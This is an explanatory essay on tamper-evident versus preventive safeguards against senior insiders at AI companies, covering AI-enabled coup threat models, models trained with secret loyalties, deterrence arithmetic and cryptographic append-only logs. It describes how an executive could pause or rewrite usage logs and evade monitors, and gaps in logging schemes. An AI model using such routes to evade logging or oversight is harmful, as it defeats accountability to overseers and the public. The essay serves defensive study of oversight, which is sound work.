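# Tamper evidence versus prevention against insiders who hold most of the keys

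## Insiders who can switch off their own safeguards

Tamper evidence and prevention are two ways of protecting something from misuse. A preventive safeguard makes the forbidden act impossible or much harder. A tamper-evident safeguard may leave the act easy, but anyone who interferes with the protected record or device leaves a sign that others can detect. Banks, pharmacies, weapons stores and computer networks use both, mostly against people who aren't authorized to be there.

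Insiders with legitimate access are harder to guard against, especially the person in charge. The head of a company or a government can often switch off the safeguards meant to bind them, by typing a password, changing a rule or giving an order. Prevention then fails, more or less by definition. People still dispute whether such a safeguard does any good, since defeating it may leave evidence, force the insider to act openly or create legal trouble. AI companies have made the dispute more pressing, because a few leaders at each could have private use of very powerful systems.

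CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or who has knowledge of them. That includes a repair contractor with a badge as well as the chairman. This section uses the term slightly more narrowly, to mean a person with legitimate authority or access inside the organisation whose safeguards are at issue. CISA's typical malicious insider is a disappointed employee who wants to get even over a missed promotion or bonus. A chief executive who misuses the company's own systems poses a different problem, because the company may profit from the misuse and the people who would normally investigate it report to the chief executive.

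A key here means any power needed to operate or switch off a safeguard. Passwords, cryptographic signing keys and approval rights all count, and so does authority over someone who holds one. An executive who has never seen the log administrator's password still holds that key in practice if the administrator follows the executive's orders.

### Safes and seals

A safe is an everyday example of prevention, and it works by delaying an intruder. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists the US government's ratings for its safes in minutes and hours. A Class 5 container, typically used for weapons, cash or jewels, should resist forced entry for 10 minutes, covert entry for 30 minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 hours. A Class 6 container, typically used for classified papers, has the same covert and surreptitious ratings but no forced-entry requirement.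 This makes sense for secrets, because breaking a cabinet open reveals the theft, while a spy who reads the papers and closes the drawer can go unnoticed.

The safe also illustrates tamper resistance, which means that interfering with a safeguard is difficult, whether or not it leaves a sign. Tamper resistance concerns attacks on the safeguard, such as drilling the lock, whereas prevention concerns the forbidden act, which here is taking the papers. But those ratings all apply to a burglar who lacks the combination, and the safe does not delay the officer who knows it.

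The seal on a medicine bottle is meant to reveal tampering rather than prevent it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* define a tamper-evident package as one with indicators or barriers which, if broken or missing, should give consumers visible evidence of tampering. The package must also be distinctive, either because nobody can duplicate it with commonly available materials or processes, or because the indicator or barrier carries an identifying mark such as a pattern or a logo. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explains that a lock delays an intruder and an alarm summons guards, while a seal only leaves evidence for later. Johnston, who then ran a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested security devices, objects to calling seals "tamper-resistant" because many break easily. Seals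 are useful because they are hard to repair, and one that nobody could break would leave no evidence. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, gives the equivalent definition for computing hardware: tampering should cause an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe.

After seven people in the Chicago area died in 1982 from Tylenol painkiller capsules laced with cyanide, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required "tamper-resistant" packaging, by which it meant packaging that would show visible signs of a breach. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) changed the term to "tamper-evident" because, in the agency's view, no packaging is tamper-proof and shoppers should stay alert. The FDA was reacting in part to two deaths in 1991 from poisoned Sudafed, a cold medicine. Those deaths occurred even though the package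 met the official standard and showed signs of tampering that the agency called "numerous and conspicuous".

Evidence of tampering is not always so obvious. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly tampered with. The experts did no better than random guessing.

Insiders raise a further difficulty, as old as seals, because they may be able to replace a seal they have broken. In the ancient Near East, people pressed a carved stamp into the wet clay stopper of a jar. Opening the jar destroyed the pattern, and Johnston notes that an intruder without the original stamp would have trouble making it again. But the steward who kept the stamp could open the jar, take some of the contents, and stamp a fresh stopper with the same pattern.

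One possible remedy works like the modern strap seals on railway wagons, each of which has a unique serial number. A yard manager with spare seals can cut one off and fit another, but the new seal will have a different number. An inspector can detect the replacement only if someone outside the manager's control has recorded the original number.

### Rules that need several key holders

The usual precaution against a single dishonest insider is to split the power. Under a k-of-n rule, n people each hold a key, and it takes any k of them acting together to open a safe or approve a payment.

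In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) showed how to require a minimum number of people to act together. The paper begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks this takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five. Each group must lack the key to at least one lock, and no two groups can lack the key to the same lock, because together they have at least six members and must be able to open the cabinet. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, one for every group of five among the other ten.

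Shamir replaces the padlocks with a curve. Suppose the secret is the number 5 and any two holders should be able to recover it. Choose at random a straight line that has the value 5 at x = 0, say q(x) = 5 + 3x. The first holder receives q(1) = 8, the second q(2) = 11 and the third q(3) = 14. The first and third can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, and so step back from 8 to 5. The first holder alone has a single point, and lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For larger k the line becomes a polynomial of degree k − 1:

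q(x) = D + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here D is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and holder number i receives the value q(i). Any k of these values determine the curve and therefore D. Because Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, every possible value of D remains equally likely to someone with only k − 1 of them, who knows no more about D than someone with none.

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the signing key, and the signing machine works with any three cards. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices.

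That guarantee covers the pieces, not the people who hold them. Shamir recommends the scheme for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and the protection weakens as that description becomes less true of the holders. The simplest case appears in the paper as a convenience. The company's president gets three pieces and can sign alone, even though the rule is still three-of-n.

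Command has the same effect and is harder to see. If an insider holds h keys personally and can count on obedience from the holders of c others, the number of people left to persuade is k − h − c. Take a finance chief with one card and two deputies who never refuse an instruction. Then 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. An inspector would find three cards, three signatories and a proper form, although only one person decided anything. (The figure c is a guess, of course. Deputies sometimes do refuse, and the finance chief may not know in advance which ones.)

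Insiders can also get around the required number of pieces. Shamir points out that a company can issue new pieces as executives join without changing the old ones, but this means that whoever issues pieces could secretly make two extra. The signing machine briefly assembles the full key and then destroys it, so someone with authority to alter the machine could have it keep a copy. Any k-of-n rule should therefore be judged by how many people can block an action, including a change to the rule itself. Under a three-of-five rule, that number may be a real obstacle for a junior employee but may be zero for the chief executive of the same firm.

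### Why the question arises for AI

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A guardrail-free model lacks those refusals, so anyone with access to it can use its full abilities for any purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what a small group, or one person, might do with such a model. It starts from the premise that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse orders or reveal them. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the same work without that check.

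Davidson and colleagues name insiders, "especially senior executives", as the most significant threat to a company's information security. These executives "might have or demand permissions" to reach guardrail-free models, and the same permissions could let them train a secret loyalty into an AI system, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The k-of-n rule can fail either way, because some executives will already hold the keys and others can tell the holders to hand them over. Davidson and colleagues conclude that security has to withstand even the most senior insiders, but concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose.

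In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that senior leaders "often have override authority on security controls". They can also present unusual access as a legitimate business need, and they may influence the internal reviews that would examine it. Override authority lets them bypass preventive controls. The other two advantages can weaken tamper evidence, because a reviewer may see the odd log entry and accept the executive's explanation, or never get to review it.

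How likely any of this is remains uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. These cases are evidence that people at the top of companies deceive outsiders when nobody holds them to account, but not of how often an AI executive would try to subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only "moderately likely", and they warn that junior engineers have hands-on access to training data and model weights, while their actions are less visible than an executive's. Their view differs from that of Davidson and colleagues partly because the subjects differ. A foreign intelligence service has many reasons to corrupt an American model, whereas a coup from inside an AI company needs someone near the top. Executives are still the hardest insiders to design for, because nearly every internal control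 depends on someone who takes their orders.

### A chief executive and five safeguards

The chief executive of a hypothetical AI company wants to use a model that has no guardrails, without leaving a record. To do this, the executive would have to get past five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Its ordinary job | The executive's power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Access approval | Two of three senior officers must agree before anyone can use the model | Is one of the three, and appoints the other two |
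| Usage log | Records who used the model, when, and what they asked | Can order its administrators to pause it or delete entries |
| Monitoring team | Reads the log and follows up anything strange | Can reassign the team or declare a project off limits |
| Release-signing key | The company's computers run only models that carry its signature | Can tell the key's custodian to sign |
| Log fingerprint | A short code computed from the log's contents, which an outside auditor keeps | None over the auditor's copy |

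The executive controls the first four. The fingerprint is a code computed from the log, and an outside auditor keeps a copy of it. If the log changes, its fingerprint no longer matches the auditor's copy.

Suppose the executive uses the model for a week and then has the log entries deleted. If the auditor had already received a fingerprint covering those entries, the shortened log won't match it. But if the executive has the log paused before the first session, the sessions are never recorded and every fingerprint still matches. The auditor's fingerprints protect only entries that were recorded, and the executive controls whether the log records anything.

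The fifth safeguard therefore depends on at least one of the four that the executive can switch off. Is it still worth having? Are the other four worth having, when the person they should restrain can defeat them all?

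## The argument for safeguards that can be defeated

The chief executive in that example can get past every safeguard inside the company, so the case for keeping them can't be that they make misuse impossible. It rests instead on what it costs to get past them:

1. To defeat the safeguard, an insider must leave evidence, commit an overt act (a step the insider cannot take without others seeing that someone has broken a rule) or accept legal exposure, which means the prospect of prosecution, civil liability or removal from office.
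2. Insiders foresee this.
3. Some of them therefore never try.
4. Others try, and people who learn of the attempt stop them.

If all of that holds, the safeguard makes harm less likely even though a determined insider could switch it off. How much less likely depends on how many insiders it dissuades. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 tempted insiders would try if nothing stood in the way, and 20 of them would succeed. If the safeguard dissuades 10 of the 40, 30 still try, and 15 of those would succeed if nobody intervened. If other people stop a fifth of those 15, the number of successes falls to 12.

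Dissuading insiders depends on what they believe about a safeguard, while stopping them depends on what it can actually do. An executive who believes that an auditor reads the log every night may behave well even if the auditor hasn't opened it for a year. A hidden log can help investigators catch an executive, but it can't discourage one who doesn't know it exists.

### Why a leader might leave a safeguard alone

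Davidson and colleagues expect even small improvements to removable safeguards to notably reduce the risk of a coup. One reason is that removing a safeguard is often difficult or needs someone else's consent. A government that buys AI systems cannot rewrite the supplier's terms of service by itself. Rules that spread decisions among several people or keep outsiders informed benefit other powerful actors, who could resist losing them. Even where one person has the formal right to abolish a safeguard, a coalition of others may be strong enough to keep it.

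The expected resistance depends on who the others are. In the hypothetical company, the two approvers the chief executive appointed may not resist at all. A government customer or a rival company is in a better position to object.

Davidson and colleagues add that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that barely slows anyone down. Colleagues also have more reason to be suspicious when a leader removes one. An executive who scraps a review that delays every experiment by a day may just want faster research, but that wouldn't explain scrapping a log that adds no work or delay for the researchers.

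Another reason is that, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who act only if they happen to find an easy chance. One of their examples is a leader with no plans for a coup who starts using a superintelligent model without guardrails. The leader learns from the model that seizing power would best serve their goals, then gets a draft plan that allows plausible deniability. Restricting access to such models could prevent the idea from coming up, even if the leader could have overturned the restriction with enough effort.

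In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that an executive who wants to seize power through AI may at some point have to do something "really egregious", such as training a secret loyalty into a model, and that this may be "a step too far". Partly for this reason, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at only about 10 percent, though he called the number "very made up".

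The history of ordinary coups loosely fits this picture. *Coups and Regimes*, an online text on political instability, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or an attempt in roughly 4 percent of country-years. About half succeeded. One would expect attempts to be rare but often successful if most plotters wait for good odds. But a determined plotter who spends years creating good odds would look the same in these figures as an opportunist who stumbles on them. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people in a position to seize power would want to.

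The opportunist argument also supports any friction, including preventive safeguards that a determined insider could overcome. A second password might deter an idle opportunist without recording anything. Tamper evidence adds deterrence only for people who would make the effort but are unwilling to leave traces.

Davidson and colleagues also appeal to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules before they know what position they will hold. Nobody yet knows who will be able to use AI to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards against whoever that turns out to be. That reason weakens once leaders can see who is ahead, which favours installing the safeguards early.

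### Five conditions

Evidence has an effect only if someone receives it and acts on it. The table lists five conditions that must hold for this to happen, with an invented probability for each. A recipient here is a person or body that gets the evidence and could act on it.

| Condition | Chance, if the conditions above it hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Something records the act | 0.9 | The executive pauses the log first |
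| The record survives | 0.7 | An administrator deletes it on request |
| It reaches a recipient | 0.6 | The executive has reassigned the monitoring team |
| The recipient understands it | 0.7 | The auditor accepts a story about a failed disk |
| The recipient acts in time | 0.5 | The board next meets in six weeks |

The chance that all five hold is the product:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13

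The evidence leads to timely action only about one time in eight, even though none of the five probabilities seems very low by itself. If each were 0.9, their product would be about 0.59.

Criminologists use the same arithmetic. *Deterrence*, Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities, beginning with the probability of arrest and the probability of conviction given arrest.

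Each estimate has to be conditional on the ones before it, which can raise or lower it. An executive with enough authority to have a log deleted may also have authority over the people who would read it, so the same power makes several of the conditions less likely to be met. But if a record has survived an attempt to delete it, the executive's power probably has limits, and the record may have a better chance of reaching someone independent than it first seemed.

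The product also limits what better record-keeping can achieve. If engineers built a log that nobody could erase, the second figure would rise from 0.7 to 1, but the total would rise only to about 0.19. If the log also captured every act, the total would still reach only 0.21, because the other three conditions concern people.

Extra routes help more, provided they are independent. If each of three independent routes has a 0.13 chance of leading to timely action, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.87³, or about 0.34. Independence is hard to get when one executive can interfere with all three.

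### If the insider wins

The main objection is that an insider who succeeds may escape punishment. Someone who has taken control of a state can appoint the prosecutor and pardon the accomplices. If only failed attempts lead to punishment, an insider who expects to win has much less reason to fear the evidence.

A small model shows how much this matters. Let V be the value of success to the insider and L the loss from failure, both compared with not trying at all, and let s be the chance of success. On average, an attempt pays if

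sV − (1 − s)L > 0, which is the same as s > L/(V + L).

With a prize of V = 100 and a loss of L = 50, the threshold is 50/150, or one third. An insider with an even chance of success will therefore try.

Let q be the chance that evidence leads someone to stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The insider's chance of success then falls from s to s(1 − q). If s is 0.5, the new chance is below one third only if q is greater than one third. Of the two products from the five conditions, one is above one third and the other is below it.

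| Chance that evidence stops the attempt (q) | Insider's chance of success | Average gain from trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +25 |
| 0.13 | 0.43 | +15 |
| 0.59 | 0.20 | −19 |

Only the stronger chain of evidence deters the insider. With the weaker chain, the insider still tries, but the safeguard stops some attempts, so about seven fewer in every hundred succeed. If the five conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of just over 0.80 to reach the threshold for deterrence.

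These results depend heavily on the insider's confidence and the size of the prize. An insider with a 0.9 chance of success would go ahead even when q is 0.59, because 0.9 × 0.41 is about 0.37, which is above the threshold of one third. If the prize is 1,000, which may be closer to how a would-be dictator sees it, the threshold falls to about 0.05. An insider with a 0.5 chance of success would then give up only if q were above 0.90.

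Past coups offer a rough guide to s. *Coups and Regimes* puts the success rate at 49.9 percent. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry of coups at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups and 408 attempted ones between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of about 54 percent. If its 281 conspiracies also count as failures, the rate falls to 41 percent. An even chance is a reasonable starting point for people who actually try, but the data mostly exclude those who didn't try because they expected to lose, and none of these plotters had advanced AI.

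L varies widely. Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, a news analysis, reports that most leaders of failed coups survive. When the leader of a democracy fails in a self-coup, a power grab by someone already in office, the usual result is impeachment and removal, as happened to South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025. Removal is a serious loss to a president with years left to serve, but it may add little for one who already expects to lose the next election or face trial after leaving office. In that case, both L and the threshold are close to zero.

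Evidence may also hurt an attempt more than the five conditions suggest, because a usurper normally needs other people to expect the attempt to succeed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If convincing evidence comes out before then, potential supporters may hold back, even if no official has acted against the plot. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, similarly says that takeovers typically require secrecy because too many people would object, except for sudden takeovers that use advanced military technology. An insider whose AI systems can replace the soldiers and officials has fewer people to convince.

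### Smaller offences

Most misuse by insiders falls well short of a coup. For example, the chief executive might use the guardrail-free model to trade shares on confidential information. The courts and the regulator will still exist afterwards, whether or not the scheme works. If the executive stands to gain 5 units from the scheme and lose 50 from exposure, even the weaker chain, with its 0.13 chance of leading to action, creates an expected loss of about 6.6, which is more than the gain.

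The requirement that the recipient of the evidence act in time is also much easier to meet here, because a prosecutor can bring a fraud case years later. The same evidence can therefore deter one plan but not another.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests requiring AI companies to send a copy of each model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a secure outside store. Executives could not later delete that copy, and testers could examine it again a few years later with better methods for finding secret loyalties. That gives executives good reason to worry if they expect to still be answerable to a court by then, but less reason if they expect to control the courts.

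Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible usurpers begin by seeking much less power than they later try to seize. At that stage they may have to break smaller rules while the board, the courts and the press can still respond, so ordinary deterrence applies to those early steps even if it fails against the last one.

### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have a formal model of someone who will cheat only if detection is unlikely. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), study secure computation, in which people who distrust one another compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Two companies might use it to find out which has the higher bid. Earlier researchers mostly assumed either a "semi-honest" participant, who follows the rules but tries to learn from the messages, or a "malicious" one, who may do anything. Protecting against malicious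 participants required a lot of computation.

A covert adversary falls between the two. It is willing to break the rules but, in Aumann and Lindell's description of business and politics, cannot accept the "embarrassment, loss of reputation, and negative press" of being caught. They measure the protection by a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest participants detect successful cheating.

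Their basic protocol provides this guarantee through a spot check. One participant prepares two scrambled versions of the program that will compute the answer. The other picks one at random to be opened, inspects it, and then uses the one still sealed. If one version is rigged, the inspector has an even chance of opening it, so ε = 1/2. With ten versions, ε rises to 9/10, because a single rigged version goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened.

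Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol almost never accuse an honest participant, because otherwise a cheat could blame the accusation on a technical fault. They note that a cheat might also claim a computer crash, but honest participants can save their work to disk at each step and restart, so an irreversible crash at the critical moment would look highly suspicious. The same reasoning applies to the chief executive who pauses the usage log and calls it an outage. The excuse is believable if logging fails every week, but much less so if the log has a backup and has never failed before.

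"Security Against Covert Adversaries" offers three versions of its definition, and two of them show how detection differs from prevention. In the intermediate version, a cheat may learn everyone's secrets and still be detected, whereas in the strongest version a cheat who is detected learns nothing. When detection is certain (ε = 1), the strongest version therefore gives full protection against malicious participants, but under the intermediate one a participant who doesn't mind exposure can still take the secrets every time. Most tamper-evident logs resemble the intermediate version, because finding the entry does not undo what an executive did with the model.

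The deterrence factor also differs from q in the coup model, because it measures only the chance that honest participants detect cheating, not whether anyone then acts. In the basic model, they can't prove the cheating to an outsider. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this drawback rules out such protocols in many practical settings. In *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi had proposed that honest participants who detect cheating also receive a certificate that they can publish or show to a judge, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent person. Asharov and Orlandi believe that the fear of public humiliation or legal trouble would then make even a small ε enough to deter cheating. Experiments on real offenders suggest some caution about this belief.

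### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether officials behave better when they expect scrutiny. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to build a gravel or stone road with a government grant, typically around $8,800. A project normally had about a 4 percent chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. In randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages, officials learned after the money was awarded but before construction began that an audit was certain. The other 325 villages served as the comparison group.

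To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft.

In the comparison villages, 27.7 percent of spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, against 19.2 percent in villages where officials expected an audit. Olken estimates the average reduction at about eight percentage points, or 30 percent of the original level. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already received an early audit did no better than those still waiting for one. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have caused the reduction,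 which directly supports the premise that insiders foresee evidence and change their plans.

But nearly a fifth of the money still vanished when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, and their administrative scores tracked the missing money reasonably well. But most of the problems were lapses such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, which are embarrassing but rarely enough to convict anyone. In terms of the five conditions, Olken had made it almost certain that someone would examine the record, while a serious response remained unlikely.

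The response to the audit findings also mattered. Auditors read them aloud at a village meeting, and the audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending in those villages would fall to about 6 percent.

Some of the misconduct shifted to hiring. The auditors did not check whether workers were related to the people in charge, and officials facing an audit gave more project jobs to family members. An executive who knows exactly what a log records may likewise turn to misconduct it doesn't record.

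Olken also tried to get more villagers to monitor the projects by sending out hundreds of invitations to public meetings and, in some villages, anonymous comment forms. On average this did little. In a later analysis, *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that it substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They suggest that people take less part in watching officials when a credible auditor is already doing it. Employees at an AI company may likewise pay less attention to what they see in the office if they assume the log will catch any misuse.

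### Certainty and severity of punishment

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Department of Justice's research arm, calls the chance of being caught a "vastly" more effective deterrent than even draconian punishment. Nagin, whose work it draws on, specifically emphasizes the certainty of apprehension.

Some of the evidence comes from sudden changes in the likely sentence. In Florida, penalties become much tougher when an offender turns 18, yet a study that Nagin reviews found only a tiny drop in offending at that age, too small to distinguish from none. Another study compared Californians who had two "strikes", and so risked at least 25 years in prison for a third, with similar offenders who had only one. The two-strike group's arrest rate was about 20 percent lower, but the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the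 prevented crimes would have. By contrast, when courts made a short jail term the near-certain result of not paying a fine, many more people paid. Nagin takes this as a reminder that a certain consequence deters only if it is unpleasant, though it needn't be severe.

The psychologist Tyler (2024) points out in *Perceptual Deterrence* that deterrence depends on how certain offenders think they are to be caught. Tyler also warns that deterrence tends to be an expensive way to achieve minor gains in compliance. For tamper evidence to deter an executive, the executive has to know that the outside auditor exists and believe that the auditor will notice a gap.

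Nagin's explanation of why apprehension matters so much gives some reason to think that executives would respond to the risk of being caught. Someone who is arrested can lose a job, social standing and the respect of friends and family before any court reaches a verdict. These losses may be worse than the legal penalty. A chief executive or a minister usually has more standing to lose than a car thief, and better lawyers to limit the legal penalty. Exposure alone may therefore deter much ordinary misconduct by senior people, even when prosecution is doubtful.

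The finding is harder to extend to people who are trying to take power. In the coup model, a larger loss L does matter. Doubling it from 50 to 100 raises the threshold to one half, so an insider with even odds is no longer better off trying. But the insider has to believe that the loss will follow, and somebody must still be able to impose it. Police officers remain in their jobs after a burglary, and arrest usually ends the burglar's plans. Detecting a coup doesn't end it unless enough people refuse to cooperate or have the means to resist.

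The village heads in Olken's study could steal from a road project, but they couldn't abolish the audit agency or cancel the next election. Many insiders at AI companies and in governments are in much the same position, and in their case the Indonesian results are encouraging. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who could remove their auditors. With insiders who have that power, the likelihood of detection matters less than whether anyone can still stop them once they are detected.

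## How a record can show that it was altered

In the hypothetical company, the auditor's copy of the log fingerprint is the only safeguard the chief executive can't reach. Its value depends on what a fingerprint can prove. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have designed logs on the assumption that someone may want to falsify them. They aim for an append-only log, where people can add entries but nobody can change or remove one without detection.

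The hardest person to design for is one with full administrator rights (root access), who can read, change or delete anything on the machine that keeps the log. *CUSTOS*, a 2020 paper by Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues on auditing operating systems, warns that root access is often enough to alter all the evidence covertly. It cites reports that 72 percent of incident-response specialists have come across tampered logs. The chief executive may not have root access but can give orders to the administrators who do.

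### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same number, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two files that share a number. The fingerprints in the running example are numbers of this kind.

To protect a whole log, the logging software can hash each entry together with the result for the entry before it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write this hash chain as

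Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry number i, Cᵢ is the code after that entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two items end to end.

In a toy version, each entry is a number and the starting code is 0. We compute each new code by multiplying the previous code by 10, adding the new entry, and taking the remainder after division by 97. The table shows what happens if someone changes the second entry from 45 to 46.

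| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 45, changed to 46 | 68 | 69 |
| 7 | 8 | 18 |
| 30 | 13 | 16 |

Every code from the altered entry onwards is different, so anyone who kept the original final code, 13, can tell that something has changed. This toy example is easy to defeat, because changing the last entry from 30 to 27 brings the final code back to 13. With a good hash function, nobody can find a change that restores the final code.

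It is simpler for an administrator to change the entry and recompute every later code. This works however good the hash function is, because a log that ends in 16 is just as consistent as one that ends in 13. A chain kept entirely inside the company therefore cannot show whether the people who run it have altered it.

The chain becomes useful once an outsider holds a recent fingerprint, a short code computed from the log. The auditor in the example is a witness, an outsider who keeps or countersigns the fingerprint so that the log's owner cannot rewrite the log unnoticed. But each fingerprint covers only the entries made before it. If the auditor receives one every midnight and the executive uses the model at nine in the morning, an administrator has fifteen hours to remove the entries and recompute the chain. Hourly fingerprints would cut that to an hour at most.

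### Keys that change after every entry

A logging machine can't always reach a witness. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey considered devices such as an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only occasionally, and computers run by someone who might later want to "rewrite history". They wanted entries already in the log to remain trustworthy even after an attacker takes over the machine. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this property for audit logs.

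Schneier and Kelsey's method protects each entry with a secret key that soon ceases to exist:

1. Before logging begins, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A₀.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a tag, which nobody can produce without that key.
3. The logging machine then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one.

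A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can derive the key for entry 502, but can't recover the key for entry 500. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every tag.

Schneier and Kelsey state the method's limits at the start. An attacker who takes over the machine can make it write anything from then on. Cryptography also can't stop anyone from deleting entries. That requires a physical safeguard, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The trusted machine also can't detect a deletion until the two machines next communicate.

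Ma and Tsudik found further gaps in 2008. Each tag covers only the entries up to that point, so an attacker can cut off the most recent entries and leave a shorter log in which every tag is valid. The trusted machine won't detect this unless it can check the log against an expected entry count. This matters because the last entries before a takeover often describe it. An attacker can also alter older entries, recompute the chain and tag the end of it with the current key, which deceives anyone who checks only the latest tag. The trusted machine detects that forgery only when it receives the full log and checks each tag.

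Their remedy is a single running tag. The machine folds each new tag into it and erases the separate ones, so an attacker can't recover one later. KennyLoggings, a later system, still has this problem. It stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries, which lets an attacker delete recent entries and restore an older tag, as Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*.

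All these designs assume that the machine had not been compromised when logging began. That is reasonable for a burglar, who breaks in later and has no access to earlier keys, but not for a chief executive who was there from the start. An administrator acting on the executive's orders could copy the first key before the machine erases it, derive every later key from it, and rewrite the entire record. If the trusted machine also belongs to the company, the executive can have its custodian hand over the key.

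Schneier and Kelsey also suggest having several machines exchange their latest hash-chain codes and write one another's codes into their own logs, so that someone who wants to rewrite one log has to rewrite the others as well. This would help against the executive if some of the machines belonged to a customer or another company, but it would do little if they all had the same administrators.

### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

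Crosby and Wallach (2009) drop the assumption that the log's owner starts out honest. In their design the owner writes and signs the log, and outside auditors demand proofs that the owner hasn't changed it.

With a hash chain, those proofs are very long. To confirm that one old entry belongs to the log, an auditor needs something for every entry between it and the latest code. Crosby and Wallach instead arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, a much older structure in which each hash covers the two below it. A tree for eight entries looks like this:

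```
                    root
              /              \
        h1-4                    h5-8
       /    \                  /    \
  h1-2        h3-4        h5-6        h7-8
  /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
```

The bottom row of the tree contains the hash of each entry. Above it, h1-2 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, h1-4 is the hash of h1-2 and h3-4, and so on up to the root, which depends on all eight entries. The owner signs the root and gives it to the auditors, who don't need to keep anything else.

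Suppose an auditor wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The owner sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
3. Hash h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. Hash h1-4 with h5-8, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the owner has altered entry 3, the result won't match. To make it match, the owner would have to find different inputs that produce the same hash, which is infeasible.

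Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and a million entries need about 20 because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, not counting the rest of the proof. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a complete proof for one entry in a log of 80 million took about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

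Auditors also need to know that today's log continues yesterday's. Suppose the log had three entries on Monday and has eight on Friday, and the auditor has kept both signed roots. The owner sends four hashes: h1-2, h3, h4 and h5-8. The auditor first recomputes Monday's root from h1-2 and h3, using blanks for entries that didn't exist yet. The auditor then replaces the blanks with h4 and h5-8 and recomputes Friday's root. If both results match the signed roots, the auditor knows that the first three entries are the same in both logs without having read them.

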